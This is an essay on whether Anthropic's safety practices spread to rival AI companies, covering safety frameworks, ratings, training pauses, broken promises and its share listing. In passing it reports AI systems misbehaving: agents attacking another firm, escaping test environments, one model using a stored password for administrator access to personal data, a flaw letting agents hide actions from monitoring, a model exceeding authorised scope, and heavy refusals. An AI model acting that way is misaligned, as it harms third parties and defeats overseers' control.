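Anthropic builds advanced models for two reasons, to do safety research and to gain influence. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, from July 2023, the company believes that nobody can lead on safety through theory and papers alone. One of its researchers, for example, was training a model to deceive people to find out whether standard methods would remove the deception. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* adds that both reasons assume powerful AI is coming whether or not careful companies build it.

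The history of safety frameworks fits poorly with the claim about influence. METR helped develop the idea without having a frontier model. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was still the strongest model on the market. Anthropic was therefore behind when it set its most widely copied example. Calvin criticised the company for saying, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that it could have handled this better.

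Having a frontier model matters more for some other practices. Only a company with a dangerous model can show how to hold one back, and governments have more reason to consult a company whose models worry them.

### Who followed whom

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **July 2023** | Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| **September 2023** | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy; METR publishes its own account of the idea a week later |
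| **October 2023** | Leading companies publish safety policies at the British government's request, before its summit at Bletchley Park |
| **December 2023** | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| **17 May 2024** | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| **21 May 2024** | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| **February 2025** | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks and xAI publishes a draft, around the deadline set at Seoul |
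| **September 2025** | California enacts SB 53, which makes frameworks compulsory for the largest developers |

The companies that signed at Seoul promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Anthropic has pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like its own within months. The order of events fits its account, but Dubach objects that similar frameworks don't prove Anthropic caused them, since shared pressure from regulators could explain them all. OpenAI announced that it was preparing a policy about a week before the Bletchley summit, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within days of each other, more than 16 months after Anthropic did. An agreed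 deadline explains that timing much better than embarrassment does. OpenAI could also have taken the idea directly from METR.

Anthropic may still have mattered by making the idea look practical. Officials at Seoul who wanted companies to set thresholds could point to one that already had, so its example may have influenced Meta through governments. Outsiders would need internal messages from OpenAI and Google, or testimony from the people who wrote their frameworks, to find out how much Anthropic's example mattered to those companies.

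Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators is the clearest evidence of one company imitating another, because he made it in direct reply to Amodei. But OpenAI's terms are narrower, which makes its commitment weaker than the one it imitated.

Some practices spread from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, before Anthropic had released a comparable document. OpenAI also withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, years before Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, that OpenAI's policy team decided not to release it, and that Jack Clark defended the decision in public. Amodei and Clark later co-founded Anthropic with others, so they already knew the practice of withholding a model.

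### What pushes a rival to copy

Amodei expects the pressure to come from customers, recruits and regulators. Anthropic's sales show that a company with a reputation for caution can bring in a lot of money, but not that customers were paying for the caution. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

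According to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it believed the market would reward safe AI, but also that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that new models drive usage, and therefore revenue. Revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, which was slow by Anthropic's standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slow growth partly to a period in which Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. If that is right, customers responded to quality, and a rival that wanted their business would copy the better model first.

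Amodei's reply to Calvin contains some of the best evidence against this part of his own theory. He listed steps Anthropic had taken in the past year at a high commercial cost. It filtered biology questions so strictly that the filters also block legitimate research, and he wrote that competitors sometimes advertise their looser rules to win the affected customers. It stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through third countries. As far as he knew, it was the first frontier company to do this and is still the only one. It also kept supporting limits on chip exports to China, and thezvi contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to stop supporting them.

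Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 followed the same pattern. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports that the Defense Secretary gave the company a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. Anthropic's resistance put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. In March, Amodei accused Altman of using the dispute to OpenAI's advantage. If a company loses customers because of a practice, its rivals have a reason to copy the practice only if something else outweighs the chance to win those customers.

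Regulators can supply that reason by making the practice compulsory. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that Anthropic supported the California legislation because Congress was moving too slowly. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to publish a safety framework, a system card for each major release and a risk report at least every six months, all of which it already produces. Anthropic (2026) says that by July it had given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

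The race to the top is most convincing when existing practice becomes law, because a legal duty also applies to rivals that don't care about their reputation. But such a law only brings laggards up to a level the leader has already reached, and SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework requires. Calvin also accuses Anthropic of sharing a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

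### How much the copies contain

In December 2024, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies' if-then commitments were often relatively vague and gave little justification. He thought this was acceptable at first, much as a company might release an early version of a product and improve it. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually answer the questions they leave open.

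In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached its framework's "High" level for biological risk and added the stronger safeguards required at that level. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier. OpenAI may have been responding to its own model's capabilities rather than to Anthropic, but its decision was an early sign that the companies' frameworks imposed some requirements.

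The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade the companies. The experts consider published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, which covers topics such as how staff can report concerns (Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025)). In the December 2025 edition, they used 35 indicators in six areas. In the scores below, an A is worth 4.

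| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) |
| **OpenAI** | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) |
| **xAI** | 0.75 (D−) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) |
| **Meta** | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) |

If Anthropic were pulling its rivals up, their scores should rise towards its own. OpenAI's did, and its gap with Anthropic fell from 0.81 to 0.36. Google DeepMind improved about as much as Anthropic, so it came no closer, while xAI and Meta ended slightly further behind. The institute changed its indicators between editions, so the gaps between companies are more informative than the rises in their scores. No company got better than a D in 2025 for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

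SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, produced a similar ranking in July 2025. It gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and rated none of them better than "weak". Both sets of ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

Transparency ratings depend heavily on what a company publishes. In its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic a full mark for disclosing how it acquires training data, because the company had listed broad categories of sources, such as public web pages and data from contractors. A rival could get the same mark by publishing a paragraph that lists its sources in similarly broad terms.

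Tests of the models can rank the companies differently from their reputations. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that the two companies tested each other's models in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude avoided false statements in one test by refusing to answer up to 70 per cent of the time.

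A company that copied Anthropic exactly would also copy its weaknesses. Wang and Soni report that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

### The price of another competitor

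OpenAI had been considering launching a chatbot in March 2023. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, which cites four people familiar with the matter, Altman heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on one, and told his staff to get a product ready as fast as possible. They released ChatGPT on 30 November. Other companies had chatbots too, so OpenAI might have hurried anyway, but the account suggests that Anthropic's existence brought the launch forward by more than three months.

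Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude early that year and held it back from release to do safety research. CSET later counted this delay as a costly signal of restraint. But OpenAI was responding to the prospect of a rival product, and the delay only gave OpenAI time to release first.

Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI later imitated each other. Around late 2024, Amodei moved Anthropic researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI succeed with them. When Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. The best-documented imitation between the two companies concerns products, and each round speeds up the race.

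Armstrong's model gives a rough estimate of how much a newcomer's good example would have to improve safety to offset the risk it adds by joining the race. With enmity and *µ* both at 1, and no team knowing any capability, adding a third team to a race between two lowers everyone's safety level from 0.5 to 0.33 and raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. The newcomer therefore does net good only if its example raises everyone's safety level by at least half, and only if the other teams can't secretly take fewer precautions than it does.

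In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic judged that the risks from its models were low and that its work to date passed a "societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that staying in business at the frontier lets it do other useful things, including making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI. This framing is reasonable, but Anthropic made the assessment itself and benefits from the conclusion.

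People also dispute whether Anthropic once promised not to advance the frontier. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, the company wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model beat its rivals on most common tests. Several people in AI safety then recalled Anthropic staff telling them privately that the company would not advance the frontier.

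In the public text, Anthropic explains decisions it had already made and promises nothing about later models, so the release did not break a written commitment. A private assurance may have been firmer, but outsiders can't check its wording or who had the authority to give it. The company benefited from an impression that it would stay slightly behind, and it has since abandoned any such position. In its prospectus, it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. thezvi interprets the same document to mean that Anthropic plans to have AI improve itself and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

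### When companies copy downwards

Rivals can also lead a careful company to lower its standards. According to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because its rivals had accepted no such constraint.

Anthropic may also have set a poor example. Calvin points out that Anthropic was the first company to comply with the law by writing a separate, weaker framework, which has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. OpenAI's narrower framework came later. Legal requirements could explain both documents, just as government pressure could explain the spread of the original frameworks. But anyone who credits Anthropic with that spread because it went first should, by the same reasoning, blame it for OpenAI's narrower framework.

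Companies have also loosened other practices, one after another. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for not training its models on users' conversations. The next month, Anthropic announced that it would start training on them unless users opted out, as OpenAI and Google already did. Demand from the Pentagon probably explains much of the shift on military use, and a shortage of good data much of the change in training. In both cases, competition made it harder for companies to refuse.

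### How Anthropic and its critics judge the record

Amodei told Calvin that he was proud of the company's record and that its costly safety measures far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. He accepted that some of those items were mistakes, but called the purchases of computing power ordinary business and said the policy changes were necessary for flexibility.

In October, a month before its shares were listed, Anthropic also published a 2026 Public Benefit Report, which it describes as taking stock of what it does for the public and of the work ahead. The first of the report's five "pillars", "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", is a goal, though it reads like a claim. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes a more modest passage, in which Anthropic admits that its safeguards sometimes block defenders and researchers and that verifying such users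 can take days or weeks. The passage supports Amodei's claim that the safeguards are costly, but it covers only Anthropic's own safeguards, so it can't show that rivals followed the company's example.

Some rivals think safety is a way for Anthropic to win. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly claimed that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie" (Fortune (2025)). In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others urged Washington not to restrict models that anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of protecting its own closed models, though Amodei said he had never advocated a ban (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). Rivals who think a safety rule is meant to give a competitor a commercial advantage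 will probably lobby against it, even if they would otherwise have copied the practice behind it.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic will keep setting an example. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors, but the founders and a majority of the voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. Such a delay might reduce the value of the shares they all now own.

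### Which copies would have stopped a racer

If a company intent on racing could adopt every practice that spreads among companies, the race to the top might make individual models safer without slowing anyone down. The test from signalling theory is whether a practice would burden such a company more than it would burden an honest company.

| Practice | Who else has adopted it | What it would cost a racer |
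|---|---|---|
| **Publishing a safety framework** | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others | Little, since it writes its own thresholds |
| **Publishing system cards** | OpenAI, which started earlier, and others | Staff time and some secrecy |
| **Filtering dangerous biology questions** | OpenAI and others, to varying degrees | Some customers, but no delay to its research |
| **Holding a strong model back from general release** | OpenAI, reportedly at the government's request | Sales, though it can still use the model itself |
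| **Admitting embedded evaluators** | OpenAI, on narrower terms | Secrecy, and far more if they could stop training |
| **Refusing Chinese-controlled customers** | Nobody, according to Amodei | Sales, as for any other company |
| **Halting work when safeguards are inadequate** | The companies that signed at Seoul, on their own thresholds | The race, if it kept its word |

A company that holds back a model may not be doing so out of caution. Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and did not release them generally until June, which probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. That is a real sacrifice for a company that makes its money from sales. But a company that expected automated research to decide the race might prefer to keep its best model for its own use, and it would look just as cautious to outsiders.

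Biology filters reduce a real danger and have spread to some extent, so they are probably the best example of a race to the top that made models safer. However, they apply to what customers can ask, and a company in a race could install them without delaying the training of its next model. Only a duty to halt would stop that training. Anthropic has given up its general version of that duty, and the companies that accepted one at Seoul decide for themselves which risks are intolerable.

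## What companies have given up to keep a promise

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training in 2026. Both had at some point promised to halt work they could not make safe, but that doesn't show that the promises worked. A promise bound a company if the company gave up something it would have kept without the promise. But a company can promise what it already meant to do, or keep a promise because it fears a lawsuit.

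Most of the known pauses followed accidents, which makes them poor evidence that a promise made the difference. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80 in 100 companies would pause after a serious accident without a promise, and 90 in 100 would with one. If a promise never makes a company less likely to pause, 80 of those 90 would have paused anyway, so the chance that the promise made the difference in any one case is 10/90, or 11 per cent. Now suppose that in a year without a serious accident, 5 in 100 would pause without a promise and 30 in 100 with one. The chance is then 25/30, or 83 per cent.

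### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic may have made the largest known sacrifice of any AI company when it delayed releasing Claude, which no public promise required it to do. It trained the first version in spring 2022, used it for safety research and did not release it until March 2023. By then ChatGPT had been out for more than three months and, by one widely quoted estimate, had reached 100 million users in its first two months. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, though nobody knows how many of those users Claude would have won.

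Helen Toner and her co-authors at CSET praised the delay in October 2023, while she was still an OpenAI director. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reported her claim that the paper's favourable comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI enraged Altman, and that he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. If she is right, Altman, a rival's chief executive, noticed the delay, or at least the praise for it, but it didn't reassure him.

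Before the delay, Anthropic had published nothing that obliged it to hold back a chatbot. It may have told people privately that it would not push the frontier forward, in which case it kept its word by waiting. But it also had ordinary reasons to wait. It was about a year old and had no consumer business, and nobody yet knew how many people wanted a chatbot. A release could also go badly. In November 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints that it made up facts.

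### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" on learning to control AI much smarter than people. It gave itself four years and set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do the work. The promise was unconditional. It was also more precise than anything in the Charter, because it specified an amount of compute, a deadline and a team to use the compute.

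OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power was also smaller than it sounds, because the words "to date" limited it to a fifth of what the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year after that, the promised amount would be about 7 per cent of the total in 2024, 2 per cent in 2025 and less than 1 per cent in 2026.

The team does not seem to have received even that amount. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with it, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it never got close to 20 per cent. Leike resigned that month. According to Hetzner, he said it had become clear that management did not intend to give his team the promised resources. OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months into the four years.

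OpenAI could say in its defence that it still had three years to deliver, and that other teams continued the research. It never made clear how it would count the 20 per cent, so it could include those teams' work. But it does not appear to have published figures that would support that defence, and after it disbanded the team, nobody inside the company had an obvious claim to the chips. OpenAI probably fell short because it wanted the same chips for its products and for training new models.

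### Promises made to governments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight commitments that companies first made in July 2023. All 16 had signed by 2024, and they received credit only for conduct they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

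A zero may mean secrecy rather than neglect, because a company gets no credit for guarding its weights well if it never describes how. A high score may include credit for things the company would have done anyway. For example, one of the eight commitments was to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, which AI companies say they do in their advertising. The study is good evidence of how far outsiders can check the promises, but not of whether the promises changed what companies did.

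Watermarking is a clearer test of what a company will give up. In their White House promise, the companies agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, but not text. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working method of marking ChatGPT's text but had not released it. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30 per cent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a rival did not. OpenAI had other worries, including that people could get around the mark. Still, the promise did not cover text, where keeping it would have lost OpenAI customers.

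At least four of the 16 companies that signed at Seoul missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework, since METR counted only 12 companies with a published policy that spring. xAI, which had published only a draft, missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August.

Reports on individual models also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, saying the release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

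The Seoul text requires companies to be open about how they carry out their commitments but sets no date for reports on particular models, so Google could argue that it had kept its word. But each of these companies launched its model without waiting for the report. Writing a report takes staff time, while delaying a launch until the report is ready can cost weeks of sales, which these companies chose not to give up.

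### Delays that a committee asked for

The power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best candidate for a rule that made a company give something up without an accident to prompt it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified on 12 May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quote, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models too. He also said it had met no pushback.

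If the committee had to ask for the delays, OpenAI's managers were presumably ready to release the models sooner. OpenAI had given the committee the power to ask, at first voluntarily and later in its agreements with two attorneys general, so the delays probably would not have happened without an earlier promise.

It is harder to know whether OpenAI gave up much by accepting the delays. It has not disclosed which models were involved, when the committee asked or how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that the committee is powerful, but it could equally mean that the delays were short, such as three days to finish a test. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that, under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee therefore acts as a check on a decision already made.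 OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the length of the two delays, which would reveal little to competitors.

### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

For two weeks in August 2026, OpenAI paused the training that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It did so under its written Preparedness Framework, which requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Astra was approaching that level in cyberattack capability. Not For Private Gain, who criticise OpenAI on most other points, cite the pause as an example of the framework having an effect.

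But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only a month earlier. When OpenAI announced new safeguards on 18 August, it cited both the attack and Astra's capabilities as reasons. Its behaviour before the attack became public suggests the attack mattered more. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by the agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June, and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. It slowed down only after Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public.

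The framework was in force throughout, but whether it required OpenAI to halt depended on its models' capabilities, and OpenAI may not have known in June how capable they were. The framework may also have influenced what OpenAI paused, even if the timing was due to the attack.

People also disagree about whether OpenAI kept the promise. It restarted the large run before updating the framework, but it had already listed protections for Astra, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and better encryption of the weights. If that list counts as specifying safeguards, OpenAI kept the promise. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised the list when it should have had standards ready.

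In September OpenAI stopped again, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. It then repaired the weaknesses they found, some of which had let agents reach the live internet or communicate when they should have been isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reproduces OpenAI's statement that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI also resumed internal use of its frontier models that day, so its researchers had presumably gone without their best tools as well as their training runs.

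The pause lasted eleven days, or 3 per cent of a year. OpenAI later wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible, but gave no figure. The company also used the time for repairs it badly needed. No known promise required the pause, and the break-out is enough to explain it, especially since OpenAI's agents had attacked another firm in July.

OpenAI also judged for itself when its defences were good enough. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had described vulnerabilities they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all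 the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

While training was still paused, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that OpenAI had authorised. Giving up a planned launch costs sales, and the framework does require adequate safeguards before release. But OpenAI had strong reasons to hold this model back even without the framework, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product and customers could sue over the damage.

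### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic's longest known delay in 2026 was to protect its model weights from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences. Until February 2026, Anthropic's own policy required roughly this kind of pause when a model needed stronger security than the company had. The news reports give no dates for the delay. If it came after February, Anthropic chose to delay when its policy no longer required it.

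A month is a lot of time to lose in this race. But a company that cared only about winning would also want to stop a competitor from stealing its best model, and might have waited just as long. The delay suggests that Anthropic is careful with its property, which would reassure rivals less than evidence that it was willing to fall behind.

Anthropic also suspended some cyber evaluations during the summer and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Any company would have stopped to investigate the incident that led to this. An error with an outside partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, and four models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system and reached an individual's personal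 data.

Anthropic also had investors to consider. In June it had submitted draft papers for a share offering, which gave it the option of going public once regulators had reviewed them. It would probably have to tell buyers of its shares about incidents like these and what it had done about them.

### Whether anyone slowed in return

No company appears to have announced that it slowed down because a rival had. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the same summer, but each did so because of its own accidents. If anything, they kept responding to each other's products. A week after Amodei called for a slower pace, three sources said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum from Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

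Wang and Soni report that Anthropic released a new version of Opus, one of its strongest models, ten days after Amodei's essay. That was 22 September, about two days into OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic was probably not taking advantage of the pause, since it must have been preparing the release for weeks and may not have known that OpenAI had stopped. The release broke no commitment, because Amodei had not promised to slow down alone. But it showed OpenAI that Anthropic would keep releasing models in the meantime.

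These pauses were also poorly suited to getting rivals to reciprocate. Osgood advised announcing concessions in advance, but a company that stops in an emergency cannot do that, and it may have resumed before its rivals can decide how to respond. OpenAI complained in November that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards. Its rivals could make a similar complaint, because for three weeks in October OpenAI had not disclosed that training had resumed.

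### Who punished the breaches

In the largest staff revolt at an AI company, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023 and demanded that Altman return as chief executive. In their letter, they accused the board of lacking care for the mission, but they did not ask anyone to apply the Charter. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. The revolt was not a vote against safety, since an independent review later found that the board had dismissed Altman over a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

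The broken promise of computing power drew a much weaker reaction. Leike and several colleagues left, and Leike joined Anthropic, a rival. Few others spoke up, although staff are the best-informed judges of a broken promise. Hetzner attributes much of the silence to a clause in OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should never have existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher there, gave up his shares to be free to talk.

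Employees have more success when they stay and many of them agree. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes internal messages from a dispute this year that apparently concerned a company statement on AI policy and politics. Changing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping a training run. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, who joined Anthropic this year for its reputation on safety and has since left, told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

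Investors seem not to have minded. In October 2024, five months after OpenAI disbanded the team that was to receive the chips, they bought shares at a price that valued the company at $157 billion. They probably cared far more about ChatGPT's growth. Investors do worry about accidents. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways a safety failure could cost shareholders money, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. The risk of such losses gives a company a reason to prevent disasters that outsiders will trace back to it, whatever it has promised, but no reason to keep a promise that slows it down without preventing any visible harm.

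Toner and her fellow former director Tasha McCauley concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, argues more narrowly that a board can dismiss a chief executive, a regulator can withdraw a licence and a researcher can resign in public, but none of these actions directly postpones the next training run. OpenAI's safety committee is a partial exception, though its known delays concern releases rather than training runs.

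### What changes when a company sells shares

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave it public shareholders, who have a stronger legal claim than staff or customers. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an untrue statement of an important fact. They do not have to prove that the company lied on purpose. The State of AI observes that talk of existential risk used to carry little risk for Anthropic, and was even useful as marketing, but that a prospectus carries liability.

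Two older cases suggest which safety promises the law would cover. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that safety came first and reported low accident rates. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders sued over those statements, and the case settled for $265 million. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke the company's published code of ethics. They lost on appeal in 2017 because the court considered the code aspirational, not a guarantee that everyone would follow it.

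Anthropic's statement that it delayed a training run by more than a month is a factual claim, like Massey's accident rates, and would be costly to invent. Its promise to delay if it has a significant lead is closer to Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics. Anthropic would be in more trouble if it told investors it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy while secretly ignoring it than if it announced that it was dropping the promise, as it did in February, because the announcement would not mislead anyone.

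Shareholders also must have lost money to sue. If Anthropic secretly broke a promise to delay a model and its shares rose after the release, investors would have no damages to claim unless the breach later led to an accident or scandal that lowered the share price. Securities law therefore makes a hidden breach more expensive, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

Lawyers will also advise a listed company to promise less. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research spending in Anthropic's draft prospectus, though a figure would have let investors see whether spending later fell. thezvi thinks the final version plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and takes it to mean that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

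Long contracts for computing power may make a pause harder to afford. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) puts Anthropic's agreements at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is about $4 billion a month, whether or not the company is training anything. thezvi puts the total at roughly $800 billion, or nearly $7 billion a month if the period is the same. Pausing one training run would cost much less, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers or for safety research. It also had $131 billion in hand by thezvi's count, enough to survive a pause of several months.

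In other ways the offering makes restraint easier. Anthropic said in the prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, so anyone who bought the shares had been warned. Its directors must weigh its public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and Anthropic told investors that the two may conflict, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and the trust appoints most of the directors, so outside investors cannot vote the managers out for going slowly. The pauses described in the prospectus do not seem to have put investors off much, since the shares opened 34 per cent above their offer price of $83.

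The same kind of warning also protects Anthropic if it is careless. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. An investor who lost money that way would have trouble claiming that the risk was not disclosed. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety, which he called a governance issue. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the filing that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

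Altman took the opposite course and ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety". Curry (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* that staying private may give OpenAI more freedom to put safety first, but also postpones the disclosures that a listed company must make. Those disclosures have some value to rivals, who could read in Anthropic's prospectus that it had held up a frontier model for more than a month. Unlike a blog post, the prospectus exposed Anthropic to a lawsuit if the statement was false.

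| Promise or act of restraint | Trigger | Cost paid | Kept? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022–23** | None; no public promise | Most of a year's sales and the chance to be first | Nothing public to keep | Caution, and little means of selling a chatbot |
| **OpenAI's 20% of computing power, 2023** | None | Apparently far less than promised | Apparently not | Other teams wanted the chips |
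| **White House commitments, 2023** | None for most | Mainly staff time | 52% on average, on public evidence | Much of it the companies would have done anyway |
| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | A deadline for frameworks; intolerable risk for a halt | Mainly staff time | Partly; several frameworks and reports late or missing | A government deadline, with launches taking priority |
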